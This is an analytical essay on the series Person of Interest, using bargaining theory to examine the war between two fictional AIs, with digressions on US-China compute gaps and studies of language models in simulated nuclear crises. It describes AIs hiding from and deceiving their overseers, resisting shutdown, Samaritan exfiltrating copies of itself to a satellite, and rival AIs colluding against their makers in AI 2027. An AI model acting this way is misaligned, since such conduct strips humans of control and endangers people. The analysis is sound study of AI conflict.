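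The Machine's human allies spend most of their time on their cover jobs. Finch teaches part-time at a college, Shaw sells cosmetics in a department store, and Reese is a police detective whose superiors send him to therapy because he shoots so many people. When Reese goes after a gang in "Panopticon", Shaw knocks him out to keep him from exposing them. In "Prophets", Root tells Finch that the Machine has not talked to her since Samaritan was activated, and that she is afraid.

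Two discoveries in "Panopticon" let the team work together again. Ali Hasan, who owns an electronics shop, has built a private telephone network out of old television aerials across New York, and Samaritan cannot trace it. Finch then notices that the marked letters in a corrected copy of his thesis form a code. The code leads him to a library book and from there to a forgotten subway station, which becomes the team's base.

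The blind spot is a convenient plot device. Claypool's code once repaired itself in ten hours, yet in nineteen months Samaritan never finds the seven altered servers, although it does find a way around them.

In "Honor Among Thieves" Shaw joins the gang of a thief whose number the Machine has provided, and the safe they rob turns out to hold a deadly virus. A government agent she trained lets her go and deletes the camera footage, but Samaritan restores it. Shaw's image is too blurred to use, so Samaritan identifies the thief with her instead. Samaritan has sent an agent, Martine Rousseau, to New York to eliminate threats. She questions the thief's last associate and tortures another criminal who knows Shaw. The trail leads Martine to the cosmetics counter, where she opens fire in "The Devil You Know".

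Greer realises that Samaritan cannot see these people, though he doesn't know why. He gives Martine a team of agents to track them down by ordinary detective work. The altered servers can make Samaritan misread a face, but a human agent can still recognise it.

Shaw hides in the subway but leaves to help the others, and Samaritan captures her in "If-Then-Else". It then tries to make her lead it to the Machine by putting her through simulated escapes, one at a time. The episode "6,741" is named after the number run so far, and the total reaches 7,053 according to the wiki. Shaw eventually escapes for real, although she cannot be sure that she is out of the simulation.

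### The hunt for the Machine

The Machine had hidden itself about two years before Samaritan found it. It impersonated a government official to confirm the order for its own removal, then left its old site piece by piece over five weeks. Person of Interest Wiki explains that the Machine had set up a company, Thornhill Utilities, which sent workers to install boxes on the power grid, and that the Machine's signals travelled through unused capacity in the copper wires. The company forbade its staff to look inside the boxes, and one worker who did so disappeared. There was no data centre for an enemy to raid, and even Finch didn't know where the Machine had gone.

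Samaritan begins to focus on the Machine after the team interferes with its election in "Prophets". It also wants to meet its rival, and draws the Machine into a brief parley in "The Cold War". By "Search and Destroy", it is using antivirus software from Sulaiman Khan's company, Castellum. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Search and Destroy*, Finch explains that the Machine's code is unique and Samaritan cannot trace it directly. Antivirus software already has permission to inspect other people's computers, which is presumably why Samaritan wants it.

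Khan suspects an AI because his company has been using far too much energy. Samaritan leaks his private emails and has him accused of embezzlement, and after his arrest it offers an inmate $50,000 to murder him. The team gets him out of jail, but Decima's agents catch him again and Greer shoots him. The software apparently does not find the Machine either, because Samaritan tries hostages instead in an episode that aired three weeks later.

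In "Asylum," Root answers a call from Shaw, who asks for help. Finch is convinced the call is a trap. Root threatens to kill herself unless the Machine helps her trace it, and the Machine gives in. The trail leads to a psychiatric hospital that Greer uses as a base. Greer's people move Shaw before Root reaches the right floor, and they capture Root and Finch. Samaritan demands the Machine's location in exchange for their lives. Both insist that the Machine refuse, but it tells them it can't lose them and gives itself up.

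The Machine turns out to be in boxes across the national power grid, so in "YHWH" Samaritan attacks the whole grid. Blackouts start on the West Coast and spread. Voltage surges and drops destroy the boxes and force what remains of the Machine towards an electrical substation in Brooklyn. The boxes were a good disguise, but they depended on power lines that Samaritan could overload.

The Machine can still send messages, and it uses them to organise its own rescue. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH*, it first rings an old payphone behind a wall in the subway base, then guides Root and Finch to the parts they need:

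- They steal self-charging night-vision goggles, apparently for the battery.
- Caleb Phipps gives them an algorithm for compressing data, and memory chips to go with it, because Finch once saved his life.
- A courier brings fifteen laptops to the substation in Finch's name.

Reese, meanwhile, is a gang's prisoner. The Machine faxes him instructions for escaping, and later tells him where to shoot as he holds off Samaritan's gunmen. Root builds a simple computer inside a briefcase, with room only for the Machine's core heuristics, the basic methods it reasons with. These are just enough to rebuild it. During the transfer, the Machine apologises to Finch for failing him and thanks him for creating it. Finch closes the case as the last surge arrives, and the shock knocks him down.

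### Rebuilding it

The briefcase can store the Machine but not run it. In "B.S.O.D." Finch finds that its battery was damaged during the escape, so he improvises a power supply. The Machine immediately starts to unpack itself onto his workstation, which is far too small. He tries to unplug the case, and the explosion and fire that follow convince him that the Machine is gone.

Root thinks some of the Machine may have survived. She and Reese bring back 300 PlayStation 3 consoles from Durchenko's hideout, and the team links them into a supercomputer. Reese uses liquid nitrogen to keep it from overheating, and the Machine restarts.

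Two months later, the Machine still cannot recognise faces reliably. In "SNAFU", Finch and Reese steal 64 GPU blade servers, computers whose graphics chips can carry out many calculations at once. Finch calls them the Machine's nervous system. Root reconnects the Machine to the government feeds through the subway's encrypted system. It now has better hardware and data, but its judgment is poor. It mistakes a play for a murder plot and a student's hoax for a real bomb threat.

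Without its sense of time, the Machine cannot tell that Root and Reese have changed since their days as killers. It locks Root and Finch in a subway carriage and hires an assassin to kill Reese. Finch restores its sense of time by showing it pictures of the people it has helped save and explaining what the team did for each. The Machine apologises, but it has paid the assassin in advance and cannot call her off, so Reese has to stop her himself.

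### Advantages that did not depend on size

The team's best move was installing the seven servers, which took only a few people but had to happen before Samaritan was switched on. Root's timing helped the team far more than the computing power of seven servers could have, because for the next year Samaritan could add agents and data centres without removing the fault the servers introduced.

The Machine also planned ahead. It could not win an open fight with Samaritan, but it could make sure the right person was nearby when the fight came. In "Blunt", more than two months before the attack on the grid, the Machine had Root take an app to Phipps's company. By "Skip" it was sending messages to Harper Rose, a con artist from an earlier case, who frees Fusco from the gang in "YHWH".

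The Machine's small size also helped it survive. Everything essential to it fitted into a briefcase, so a few people could carry it away and rebuild it. But it could protect nobody for a long time afterward, and once rebuilt, it nearly killed one of its rescuers.

Samaritan does not use all of its strength. In "YHWH", when Control expects it to bomb the Supreme Court, Greer laughs and tells her that Samaritan would never draw such attention to itself. He says real control is invisible and interferes only when necessary. As long as Samaritan wants to rule in secret, it has to avoid methods that would expose it, such as an open nationwide manhunt.

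The team members' loyalty to one another is less clearly an advantage. It lets Shaw hold out in captivity and brings Phipps and others to the Machine's aid. But it also leads Root into the trap at the hospital and makes the Machine give up its location.

### Computing gaps between real rivals

Computing power is also very unequal in the real world. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world.

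Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip from the American company Nvidia. If that is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, the American site has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be only 12% of Colossus 2's present capacity.

Comparing two sites does not give the gap between two countries, so chip production is a useful second measure. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, implies a much wider gap, claiming that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. These figures are hard to reconcile, because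 a hundredfold rise from a twenty-fifth would give Huawei four times Nvidia's current output. They may start from different years or count different things.

The gap could be smaller if China can buy chips abroad. The Council calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them busy. In a longer report, Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

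A rival can train models on weaker hardware, but doing so costs more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* reported in January 2026 that people in the Chinese industry were playing down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States.

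How far a follower falls behind also depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to train. Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every H months, and that both sides learn the same methods at the same time. If the leader has g times as much computing power, the follower can match the leader's present capability after log₂ g halvings:

lag = H × log₂ g

A site with 7% of another's capacity is 14 times smaller. For that gap, and for the 25-fold gap in chip output, the lag comes to:

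| Halving time H | 14-fold gap | 25-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 46 months | 56 months |
| 6 months | 23 months | 28 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 14 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag but makes each month of the lead more valuable. Putting this lag into the earlier formula for a head start, 2^(L/T), gives a capability ratio of g^(H/T), where T is the time in which capability doubles. If H and T both fall by half, the follower is fewer months behind, but the capability ratio does not change.

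The formula underestimates how good a single model a follower could train, because the follower can also train it for longer. If the chips and software worked equally well, a run that took ten days at Colossus 2 would take about 143 days at Horinger. But Colossus 2 could complete another thirteen runs of the same size in that time, or use the capacity to run many more AI agents.

A developer at this scale could not hide as the Machine did. Khan detected Samaritan from his company's energy use, and Epoch AI similarly estimates a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. The Horinger data centre has 170 megawatts of power for its computers alone, and satellite images show where the builders demolished villages to make room for it.

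## Talks, threats and why the two systems did not settle

For most of its first year, Samaritan cannot attack the Machine because it does not know where the Machine is. In "The Cold War", it tries to draw the Machine out by first showing how it can help a city and then how it can harm one.

### Two days in New York

Reese is watching Rachel Farrow, who plans to kill her abusive husband. Jeremy Lambert, one of Samaritan's agents, gets to her first and talks her out of it, then poisons her husband. Samaritan has begun taking the Machine's cases, and Lambert speaks into a camera to let the Machine know.

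For a day Samaritan runs New York the way it would like to run everything. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, it makes the trains run as well as possible and lowers the crime rate, partly by killing guilty people without trial. Lambert then tells Root that Samaritan wants to talk, but the Machine refuses.

Samaritan's next display is a day of unchecked crime. It releases a large amount of private information, traffic comes to a standstill, and Fusco's precinct can't keep up with the violence. The blogger Mark Oshiro, in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’*, notes that seven people in witness protection die after someone exposes their identities with Samaritan's help. Samaritan has very little to lose from the chaos because it doesn't care who gets hurt. The Machine agrees to a meeting because it cares about the victims.

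Root goes to a school in New Rochelle to speak for the Machine. Samaritan speaks through a young boy, Gabriel Hayward. It argues that people will destroy themselves without structure, and that from now on the only thing they need to believe in is Samaritan. The Machine replies that it, unlike Samaritan, has a moral code, and defends people's freedom to choose for themselves. Samaritan says it will destroy the Machine and then asks, according to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap*, "Will you give your life to save your human agents?"

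That question is the closest either side comes to stating terms. Samaritan wants the Machine dead and everyone else obedient, and in return it offers only the lives of a few people. The Machine asks for nothing for itself. It wants humanity left free, which Samaritan could grant only by giving up its whole plan. Neither suggests sharing the work, although they could have divided it as the government and Finch had for years, with the government taking the terrorist cases and Finch the ordinary murders.

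In an io9 interview with the show's creators a month later, the interviewer described the meeting as an attempt to build a rapport that Samaritan gave up on. The dialogue only slightly supports this. Samaritan says it came to look inside the mind of "a fallen god" and learn from its mistakes, which suggests curiosity about a rival it already expects to kill. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* more persuasively treats the two days and the meeting as one long argument for why Samaritan should rule, with the stakes rising at every step. The last step comes at the end of the episode, when Samaritan gets into the New York Stock Exchange's systems and starts a crash.

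### Threats that worked and an offer that did not

Samaritan gets much further with the US government. In "Control-Alt-Delete" it sends Gabriel to the White House to ask for a meeting with the President. The chief of staff is amused, so the boy correctly predicts exactly where the market will close that day. When Control insists on seeing the suspect's laptop, Samaritan's representative cuts off her supply of intelligence. io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* describes how she and her superior give in, because without Samaritan they have no information at all. They could end the standoff by dropping one request, an option the Machine did not have because Samaritan wanted it dead.

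The Machine gives way once, in "Asylum", when it trades its location for the lives of Finch and Root. Samaritan attacks it through the power grid in the next episode.

The only proposal to share power comes near the end, in ".exe". Finch has got into NSA headquarters and is preparing to release ICE-9 when Samaritan's agents seize him and take him to Greer. Greer urges him to join them so that the two systems can rule together. Finch refuses. Accepting would have meant trusting a side that had spent over a year trying to kill him, and the two systems would still have ruled people who had not agreed to it.

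The conversation also harms Finch, because Greer learns from it that only Finch can set off the virus. Until then, Greer was unsure how the virus worked, so he had a reason to keep Finch alive and talking. He then locks himself in a room with Finch, and Samaritan removes the oxygen. Greer dies, but the Machine helps Finch get out.

### Why a settlement should exist

Two systems that can plan a war can also work out what they will lose by fighting it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated why states fight despite such losses as the central puzzle about war between them. Fighting uses up things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have given them. Saying that one side expected to gain, or that no world government was there to stop it, doesn't solve the puzzle, because neither answer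 explains what kept the two sides from finding such an agreement.

Suppose Samaritan and the Machine are fighting over a prize worth 100. Samaritan has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins.

- To Samaritan, war is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.
- To the Machine, war is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

The Machine should accept any share above 20, which leaves Samaritan with anything up to 80. So every split that gives Samaritan between 60 and 80 is better for both than fighting. If p is the first side's chance of winning, and a and b are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, the range of acceptable shares for the first side is:

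from p − a to p + b

The width of that range is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from the war. A side's strength moves the range up or down without closing it. The Machine's weakness should therefore get it a worse deal, but doesn't in itself prevent peace.

The day of unchecked crime makes sense in these terms because costs include anything a side would hate to lose, and the Machine hates to lose people. If the prospect of more such days raised its cost of war from 10 to 30, the top of the range would rise from 80 to 100, and Samaritan could demand the whole prize. Samaritan more or less demanded this, and the Machine still refused. Perhaps the Machine thought its chance of winning was better than 30%. It may also have judged that people would suffer more under Samaritan's peace than in the war, so surrender would not have avoided the cost.

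The result depends on three assumptions: that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon found all three fairly easy to accept for states. He then identified three causes that could still prevent a deal: private information, promises that cannot bind, and stakes that cannot be divided.

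### Private information

Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, so each may overestimate its chance of winning. Suppose Samaritan puts its chance at 70% and the Machine puts its own at 60%. Samaritan then wants at least 60 of the 100 there is to share, and the Machine wants at least 50, so no split can satisfy both.

The two sides could in principle share information until their estimates matched, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and some information is useful only while it is secret. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence about the enemy, gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Telling the Russians about this estimate might have made them more willing to compromise. But they would have had no reason to believe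 it without proof, and any proof would have revealed the plan of attack.

The Machine has the same difficulty with the seven altered servers. They are the best evidence that it is stronger than it looks, but it cannot mention them because Samaritan would repair them. Samaritan can prove its strength more easily, because it can demonstrate its control over a city without losing that advantage. The Machine can learn a lot about Samaritan's abilities from its two days in New York, but nothing about whether Samaritan would keep an agreement.

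Even so, ignorance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to a settlement in the series. Fearon borrows a principle from the economist John Harsanyi, that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. The two systems watch the same feeds, so they ought to disagree less than Russia and Japan did. The Machine also sees its own position realistically. In "If-Then-Else", with the team cornered at the stock exchange, it considers many plans and chooses one that gives them roughly a 2% chance of survival.

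### Stakes that cannot be divided

Samaritan describes itself as a god with no need for another. If only one system can rule, there may be no settlement that both would prefer to war.

Fearon thought this was the weakest of the three causes. Most disputes have several parts, and one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession elsewhere. When there is only one prize, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. The two AIs could have divided the world by type of case or by territory, or drawn lots to decide which would shut down.

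Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are not really a separate explanation for war, because such cases are commitment problems. A fair lottery would give each side the same odds as a war and do less damage, but someone would have to make the loser accept the result. It is hard to imagine either the Machine or Samaritan switching itself off after losing the draw.

### Promises that cannot bind

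A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it later. They may fail to agree even if they know everything about each other. Fearon used this to explain preventive war, in which a country attacks a rival because the rival is growing stronger.

In a simple example, there are ten periods, each worth 100. If the two sides go to war, each side loses 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. The weaker side has a 50% chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 5% chance from the second period onwards.

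| What the weaker side does | Calculation | Value to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fights in the first period | 50% of 1,000, less 10 | 490 |
| Keeps the peace | 100 now, then 5% of 900, less 10 | 135 |

The peace calculation generously assumes that the rising side hands over the entire first period to avoid a war. After that, the weaker side can count only on what it could get by fighting at the new odds, 35 over the nine remaining periods, because the rising side has no reason to leave it more.

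Both sides can see that they would do better by splitting everything equally in each of the ten periods. Each would get 500, compared with 490 from a war in the first period. But the rising side would have to keep handing over half long after it could take nearly everything, and nobody can force it to. So the weaker side attacks.

In this example, a much smaller fall in the odds would also be enough. Peace gives the weaker side 90 plus 900 times its later chance of victory, which is less than 490 once that chance falls below about 44%. A more harmful war would favor peace, but with the odds falling to 5%, the harm to the weaker side would have to reach 400 before it preferred peace. When the stakes last a long time and war does little harm by comparison, a slight decline in the odds can make an attack rational.

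In this account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it also fears invasion. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russian power was growing, although he doubted that it caused the war by itself. He also saw a remedy in the old diplomatic practice of compensation. A state that gained territory would let its neighbours gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. For Samaritan, the equivalent would have been to give the Machine some of its own data centres.

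### The wrong side attacks

In the show, the roles seem to be reversed. Samaritan is growing stronger and does most of the attacking, while the Machine has lost its lead and hides.

The Machine's behaviour fits the example better if the story starts before Samaritan came online. The Machine's chances were best then, and in "Death Benefit" it apparently called for a preventive strike on Congressman McCourt, which Reese would not carry out. Once Samaritan was running, the Machine was like the weaker side in the second period of the example, when a fight is worth only 35. Hiding was then a sensible way to keep what it had.

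Samaritan's choice of war is harder to explain. In the model, a side that has already become much stronger can get nearly everything by asking, so it should not need a war. The show may differ from the model because nobody knows where the Machine is and because the Machine is software.

The Machine could not prove that it had disarmed. Inspectors can count missiles or visit a factory, but the Machine could delete itself in front of witnesses and still have a copy elsewhere. The end of season 4 shows how small such a copy can be. The Machine also could not prove that it would stay weak, because much of its weakness came from limits that Finch could lift. Samaritan, despite its resources, might therefore have had more to fear from the future than the Machine did.

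The same ten-period example illustrates how strong that motive could be. Suppose Samaritan has a 95% chance of winning now, but expects only a 50% chance if Finch removes the limits after the first period. Fighting at once is worth 940 to it. If it waits, it can count on at most 540, even if the Machine gives it the whole first period. With these numbers, Samaritan is the declining power, and in Fearon's model it should attack.

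Inspection would make matters worse. To show Samaritan what hardware it had, the Machine would have to reveal its location, which would let Samaritan destroy it. Fearon compares this kind of danger to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust one. Repeated dealings don't help as they do in ordinary business, because trusting wrongly even once is fatal.

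Suppose again that the two systems are dividing a single prize of 100 and each loses 10 if they fight. If Samaritan would win 90% of the time by striking first but only 50% if the Machine struck first, Samaritan needs a share of at least 80 to refrain from attacking. The Machine will refrain only if Samaritan's share is 60 or less, so no division satisfies both. While the Machine stays hidden, Samaritan cannot strike first, so the secrecy that rules out a treaty also prevents open war. The trade in "Asylum" ended that protection. Fearon describes a similar risk with strategic territory, where giving up a small piece of land can make a country much less able to resist the next demand.

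The ease of copying software explains very well why Samaritan would not trust a treaty, but it explains less well why war looked any better. If Samaritan cannot check that the Machine has disarmed, it cannot check that it has killed the Machine either. It destroys the boxes on the power grid, but the core code leaves Brooklyn in a briefcase. Since a victory over the Machine may not last, it is worth less than 940.

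Nolan's remark about Samaritan "strangling its rivals in the cradle" suggests a way round this. He was talking about AIs that did not exist yet, which are the easiest to stop because an unfinished system has no copies and nowhere to hide. Plageman told io9 that he was more interested in what the Machine would have to do to ensure its own survival.

Samaritan may also not have wanted a share. The states in Fearon's model want territory or influence, and they want to avoid the losses of war. An AI that wants to be the only one of its kind would count any treaty that let its rival survive as a loss, so no set of promises would help. The speech about believing in one thing suggests this, and the show's writers also needed a villain who would refuse a deal that gave it 80%.

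### What rival AIs could promise each other

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries competing to build advanced AI. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war. A country that expects its rival to have overwhelming power in a few years is in much the same position as the weaker side in the table, and its rival's promise to use that power kindly is hard to enforce.

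Agreements between the AIs themselves might be easier or harder to keep. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes up the question from Fearon's starting point. One possibility it considers is that programs could read one another's code. A person cannot prove what they will do next year, but a program might show that it is built to keep a bargain as long as the other side is built the same way. The Machine and Samaritan could not have used this method, because sharing their code would have revealed their weaknesses to each other. Reading a program's code also doesn't show that the program is the one in charge or the only copy.

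Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful. The Machine might have come to care about some worthless object as much as it cared about the people of New York. Samaritan could then have threatened the object with the same effect, and nobody would have died if it had carried out the threat. This fails if the blackmailer doesn't believe the new goal is genuine, or if the AI's human allies don't share it and keep acting to protect people.

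*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of AIs into three kinds. In miscoordination, AIs with the same aim fail to work together. In conflict, AIs with different aims fight or obstruct one another. In collusion, AIs cooperate when people would rather they didn't. The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal information and commitment problems, which are Fearon's two main causes of war.

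The two systems in *Person of Interest* fight, but in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, rival AIs collude. An American and a Chinese AI, neither of which really shares its makers' aims, negotiate a treaty on behalf of their governments. They design a joint successor, and both countries replace their AI chips with tamper-evident ones that run only the successor. People on both sides celebrate the end of the arms race. But the successor serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims, and it later kills nearly everyone. The scenario is fiction, like the show, though the AI Futures Project wrote it as a forecast.

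The special chips in *AI 2027* address the problem of verifying an agreement. Limits on hardware are easier to check than limits on software, because software is easy to copy and hide, while the computers needed to run a powerful AI are not, at least for now. The Machine's history partly supports this, since the briefcase could store it but not run it. A treaty limiting hardware would not have stopped the Machine from surviving, but it might have kept it harmless, and would have left it unable to defend itself against Samaritan.

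*AI 2027* also warns against treating peace between AIs as the goal. If Finch had accepted Greer's offer and Samaritan had kept its word, the war would have ended and nobody outside that room would have had a say in it.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Nobody has watched two superintelligences bargain, but researchers have put ordinary language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, and the games lasted 329 turns in total.

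In every turn, both players went through the same steps:

1. They assessed the situation and their opponent.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do, then privately chose what they would actually do.

The models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, without numbers to rank them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

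Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes became less violent but never offered anything.

Threats also worked badly. Opponents backed down 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level, and only 18% of the time after the actual use of nuclear weapons or something worse. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. It lasted 40 turns, and one side slowly lost territory, but neither went beyond nuclear warnings. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those games an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 further than it had chosen to go.

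The design of the games makes this much weaker evidence than it first appears that AIs would behave as Samaritan did. Every game ended with a winner, and the models had no treaty to sign, so a concession could only bring a player closer to losing. They had little opportunity to reach a deal within Fearon's acceptable range. Payne also gave the models roles, including a risk-taking leader, and a model may bargain differently when it acts for itself.

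Payne offers two possible reasons for the lack of concessions. Training may make escalation easier for models to learn than giving in, or the models may believe that any concession would ruin their reputation. Some of what they wrote hints at the second reason. In one game, Claude reasoned that backing down would show rivals all over the world that pressure worked on it, although the game had only two players and the other rivals existed only in the story. Fearon describes the same motive in states and notes that people sometimes use it to explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam.

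Some of the games were about rising and declining powers. Payne reports that in every one of these games the models talked about acting before it was too late, and counts this as support for theories of preventive war. But the rising power's instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so the models were partly repeating what they had read. The line also gave the rising power the same reason to attack quickly as a declining power, because its chance was about to disappear. According to Fearon, a rising power with years of growth ahead should wait.

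GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no time limit, and won six of eight when there was one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one. These are small numbers, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have mattered. But the change in GPT-5.2 fits Fearon's model. A losing side with no deadline can hope to recover, so it has some reason to be patient. It no longer has that reason when the last turn is approaching and defeat is otherwise certain.

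GPT-5.2's opponents did not expect it to escalate. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude had almost won by turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted another threat. The models had learned from experience that GPT-5.2 held back, but it stopped doing so when it ran out of time. Samaritan had similar grounds for expecting restraint from Finch, who had kept the Machine from fighting for most of the war.

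## How the virus destroyed both systems

When Finch gives up that restraint, he chooses to destroy both systems rather than ask the Machine to defeat Samaritan. He steals a computer virus called ICE-9 and releases it inside NSA headquarters.

The US Department of Defense developed the virus, and Person of Interest Wiki's *ICE-9 Virus* lists its purpose as unknown. The virus is named after ice-nine, a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid below 45.8 °C and turns any ordinary water it touches into more ice-nine.

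### A stolen virus and a spoken password

In the episode "Synecdoche", Finch takes the ICE-9 virus from Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio, Texas. He follows a man who has access to the base, and the Machine deals with the security force. When a guard catches him, Finch escapes by blackmailing the guard, who has a very ill daughter. The review site Flickering Myth took the scene as proof that Finch was now ready to take drastic, dark steps.

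Person of Interest Wiki records no attempt by Samaritan to prevent the theft. Samaritan was already hunting Finch and had sent many gunmen after him one episode earlier, but it apparently didn't expect him at a base in Texas. It had also had nineteen months, with the government's secret approval, to get the virus destroyed or moved. Failing to do so was a very odd oversight for a system with a standing mandate to protect itself.

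At the start of ".exe", Finch breaks into the house of Richard Barnett, a hacker who sold Russia's security service a module for spreading spyware through American technology firms. Barnett can't call the police without exposing the sale. Finch adds the module to ICE-9 so that the virus will spread.

Finch also adds a voice password, "Dashwood", the name of the family in *Sense and Sensibility*, the novel he used when he proposed to Grace. The password keeps the virus from being released by accident or in the wrong place. It also makes the attack depend on Finch staying alive and free long enough to say it.

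### Inside Fort Meade

To get into the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, Finch and the Machine kidnap Emile Bertrand, a NATO intelligence official. Finch poses as Bertrand's driver to pass the gate, puts him to sleep with a tranquilizer dart, and goes in under his name. The Machine has already altered Bertrand's stored eye scan to match Finch's. At the security check, it makes a scanner show a gun in another visitor's bag, which distracts the guard who was about to examine Finch's papers.

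Those checks fail because the Machine can reach the computers behind them. But the building's copper mesh blocks radio signals, so the Machine loses contact with Finch once he is inside. He uploads ICE-9 to the NSA's internal network, but Samaritan's agents seize him before he can speak.

At this point Samaritan has nearly won. The virus is on its network but inactive, and Greer is holding Finch, the only man who can start it. Greer offers to share power, but Finch refuses and, according to TVmaze's *exe Recap*, says he would never cede control to an AI. From this Greer concludes that Finch can't have trusted the Machine with the password either, and he has Samaritan suffocate both Finch and himself.

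The plan fails because Reese and Shaw help the Machine reach Finch. The Machine had sent them the number of one of Greer's aliases, then the coordinates of Fort Meade and a shelf number in an evidence store there. They dress as military police and get in through the recycling plant next door. The shelf holds a wireless modem that belonged to Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013. Once they connect it to a military data line, the Machine can get past the copper mesh, and it shows Finch the door code on his phone.

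Greer's reasoning was also partly wrong. Finch had not shared the password, but the Machine had known it all along. It tells Finch this only at the end, because it wants the choice to be his. Greer's death might still have saved Samaritan if Finch had died too and the Machine had refused to make the choice without him. Greer's plan also assumes that Samaritan could not delete or isolate the virus, and it isn't obvious why a superintelligence couldn't do that on a network it controlled.

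The Machine empties the building with a false bomb threat. Reese and Shaw refuse to leave without Finch, but when Samaritan's men ambush them, he slips away and locks a door between himself and the other two. As a last defence, Samaritan warns Finch that the virus will destroy his own creation too. But the Machine has already accepted its death and has just shown Finch a simulated world in which Samaritan rules unopposed, so he says the password anyway.

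### Two dying systems

ICE-9 works slowly. In "return 0", on the second day after the virus's release, both systems are still working, though badly. The Machine can no longer tell the present from its memories. Samaritan's picture of the world is full of glitches, but it can still find people and pay others to kill them.

| What Samaritan tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Its agents dig up Root's body for her cochlear implant, a hearing device, which reveals the team's base. They attack Shaw at the grave. | The Machine warns Shaw and sends a hearse for her to escape in. |
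| It exposes Reese to his police superior and pays corrupt officers to shoot him and Fusco. | The Machine hires snipers through its front company, Thornhill. |
| Jeffrey Blackwell leads a squad to the subway base to destroy the Machine. | Fusco and Shaw blow open an old tunnel and leave in the Machine's train. |
| Gunmen attack Finch and Reese in the bank vault that holds its backup. | They wound Finch, but Reese stops them all. |
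| It fills the screens in Times Square with scenes of human violence and offers to save humanity. | Finch keeps walking. |
| It fires a Navy cruise missile at an antenna that the team needs. | The team finishes using the antenna before the missile lands. |

The Machine blocks the first three attempts while the same virus is destroying it. If ICE-9 had destroyed the Machine faster than it destroyed Samaritan, Shaw, Reese and Fusco would probably have died on Monday night, and nobody would have reached the backup.

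### The backup that got out

Samaritan keeps a copy of itself on servers in the vault of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the virus can't spread to it. Finch gets in by telling a guard that he is carrying a thermonuclear bomb tied to his heartbeat. He has no bomb, and his heart monitor is a fitness tracker, but the guard clears the building. Reese uses knockout gas on the men outside the vault.

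Finch connects his laptop to the servers and infects them. According to TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*, Samaritan then sends compressed versions of itself out over fibre-optic lines. Finch intercepts and infects them one at a time, but one escapes to a building in Midtown Manhattan, where an antenna can send it to a Russian satellite. There it could wait until people have cleaned up the virus, and then come back.

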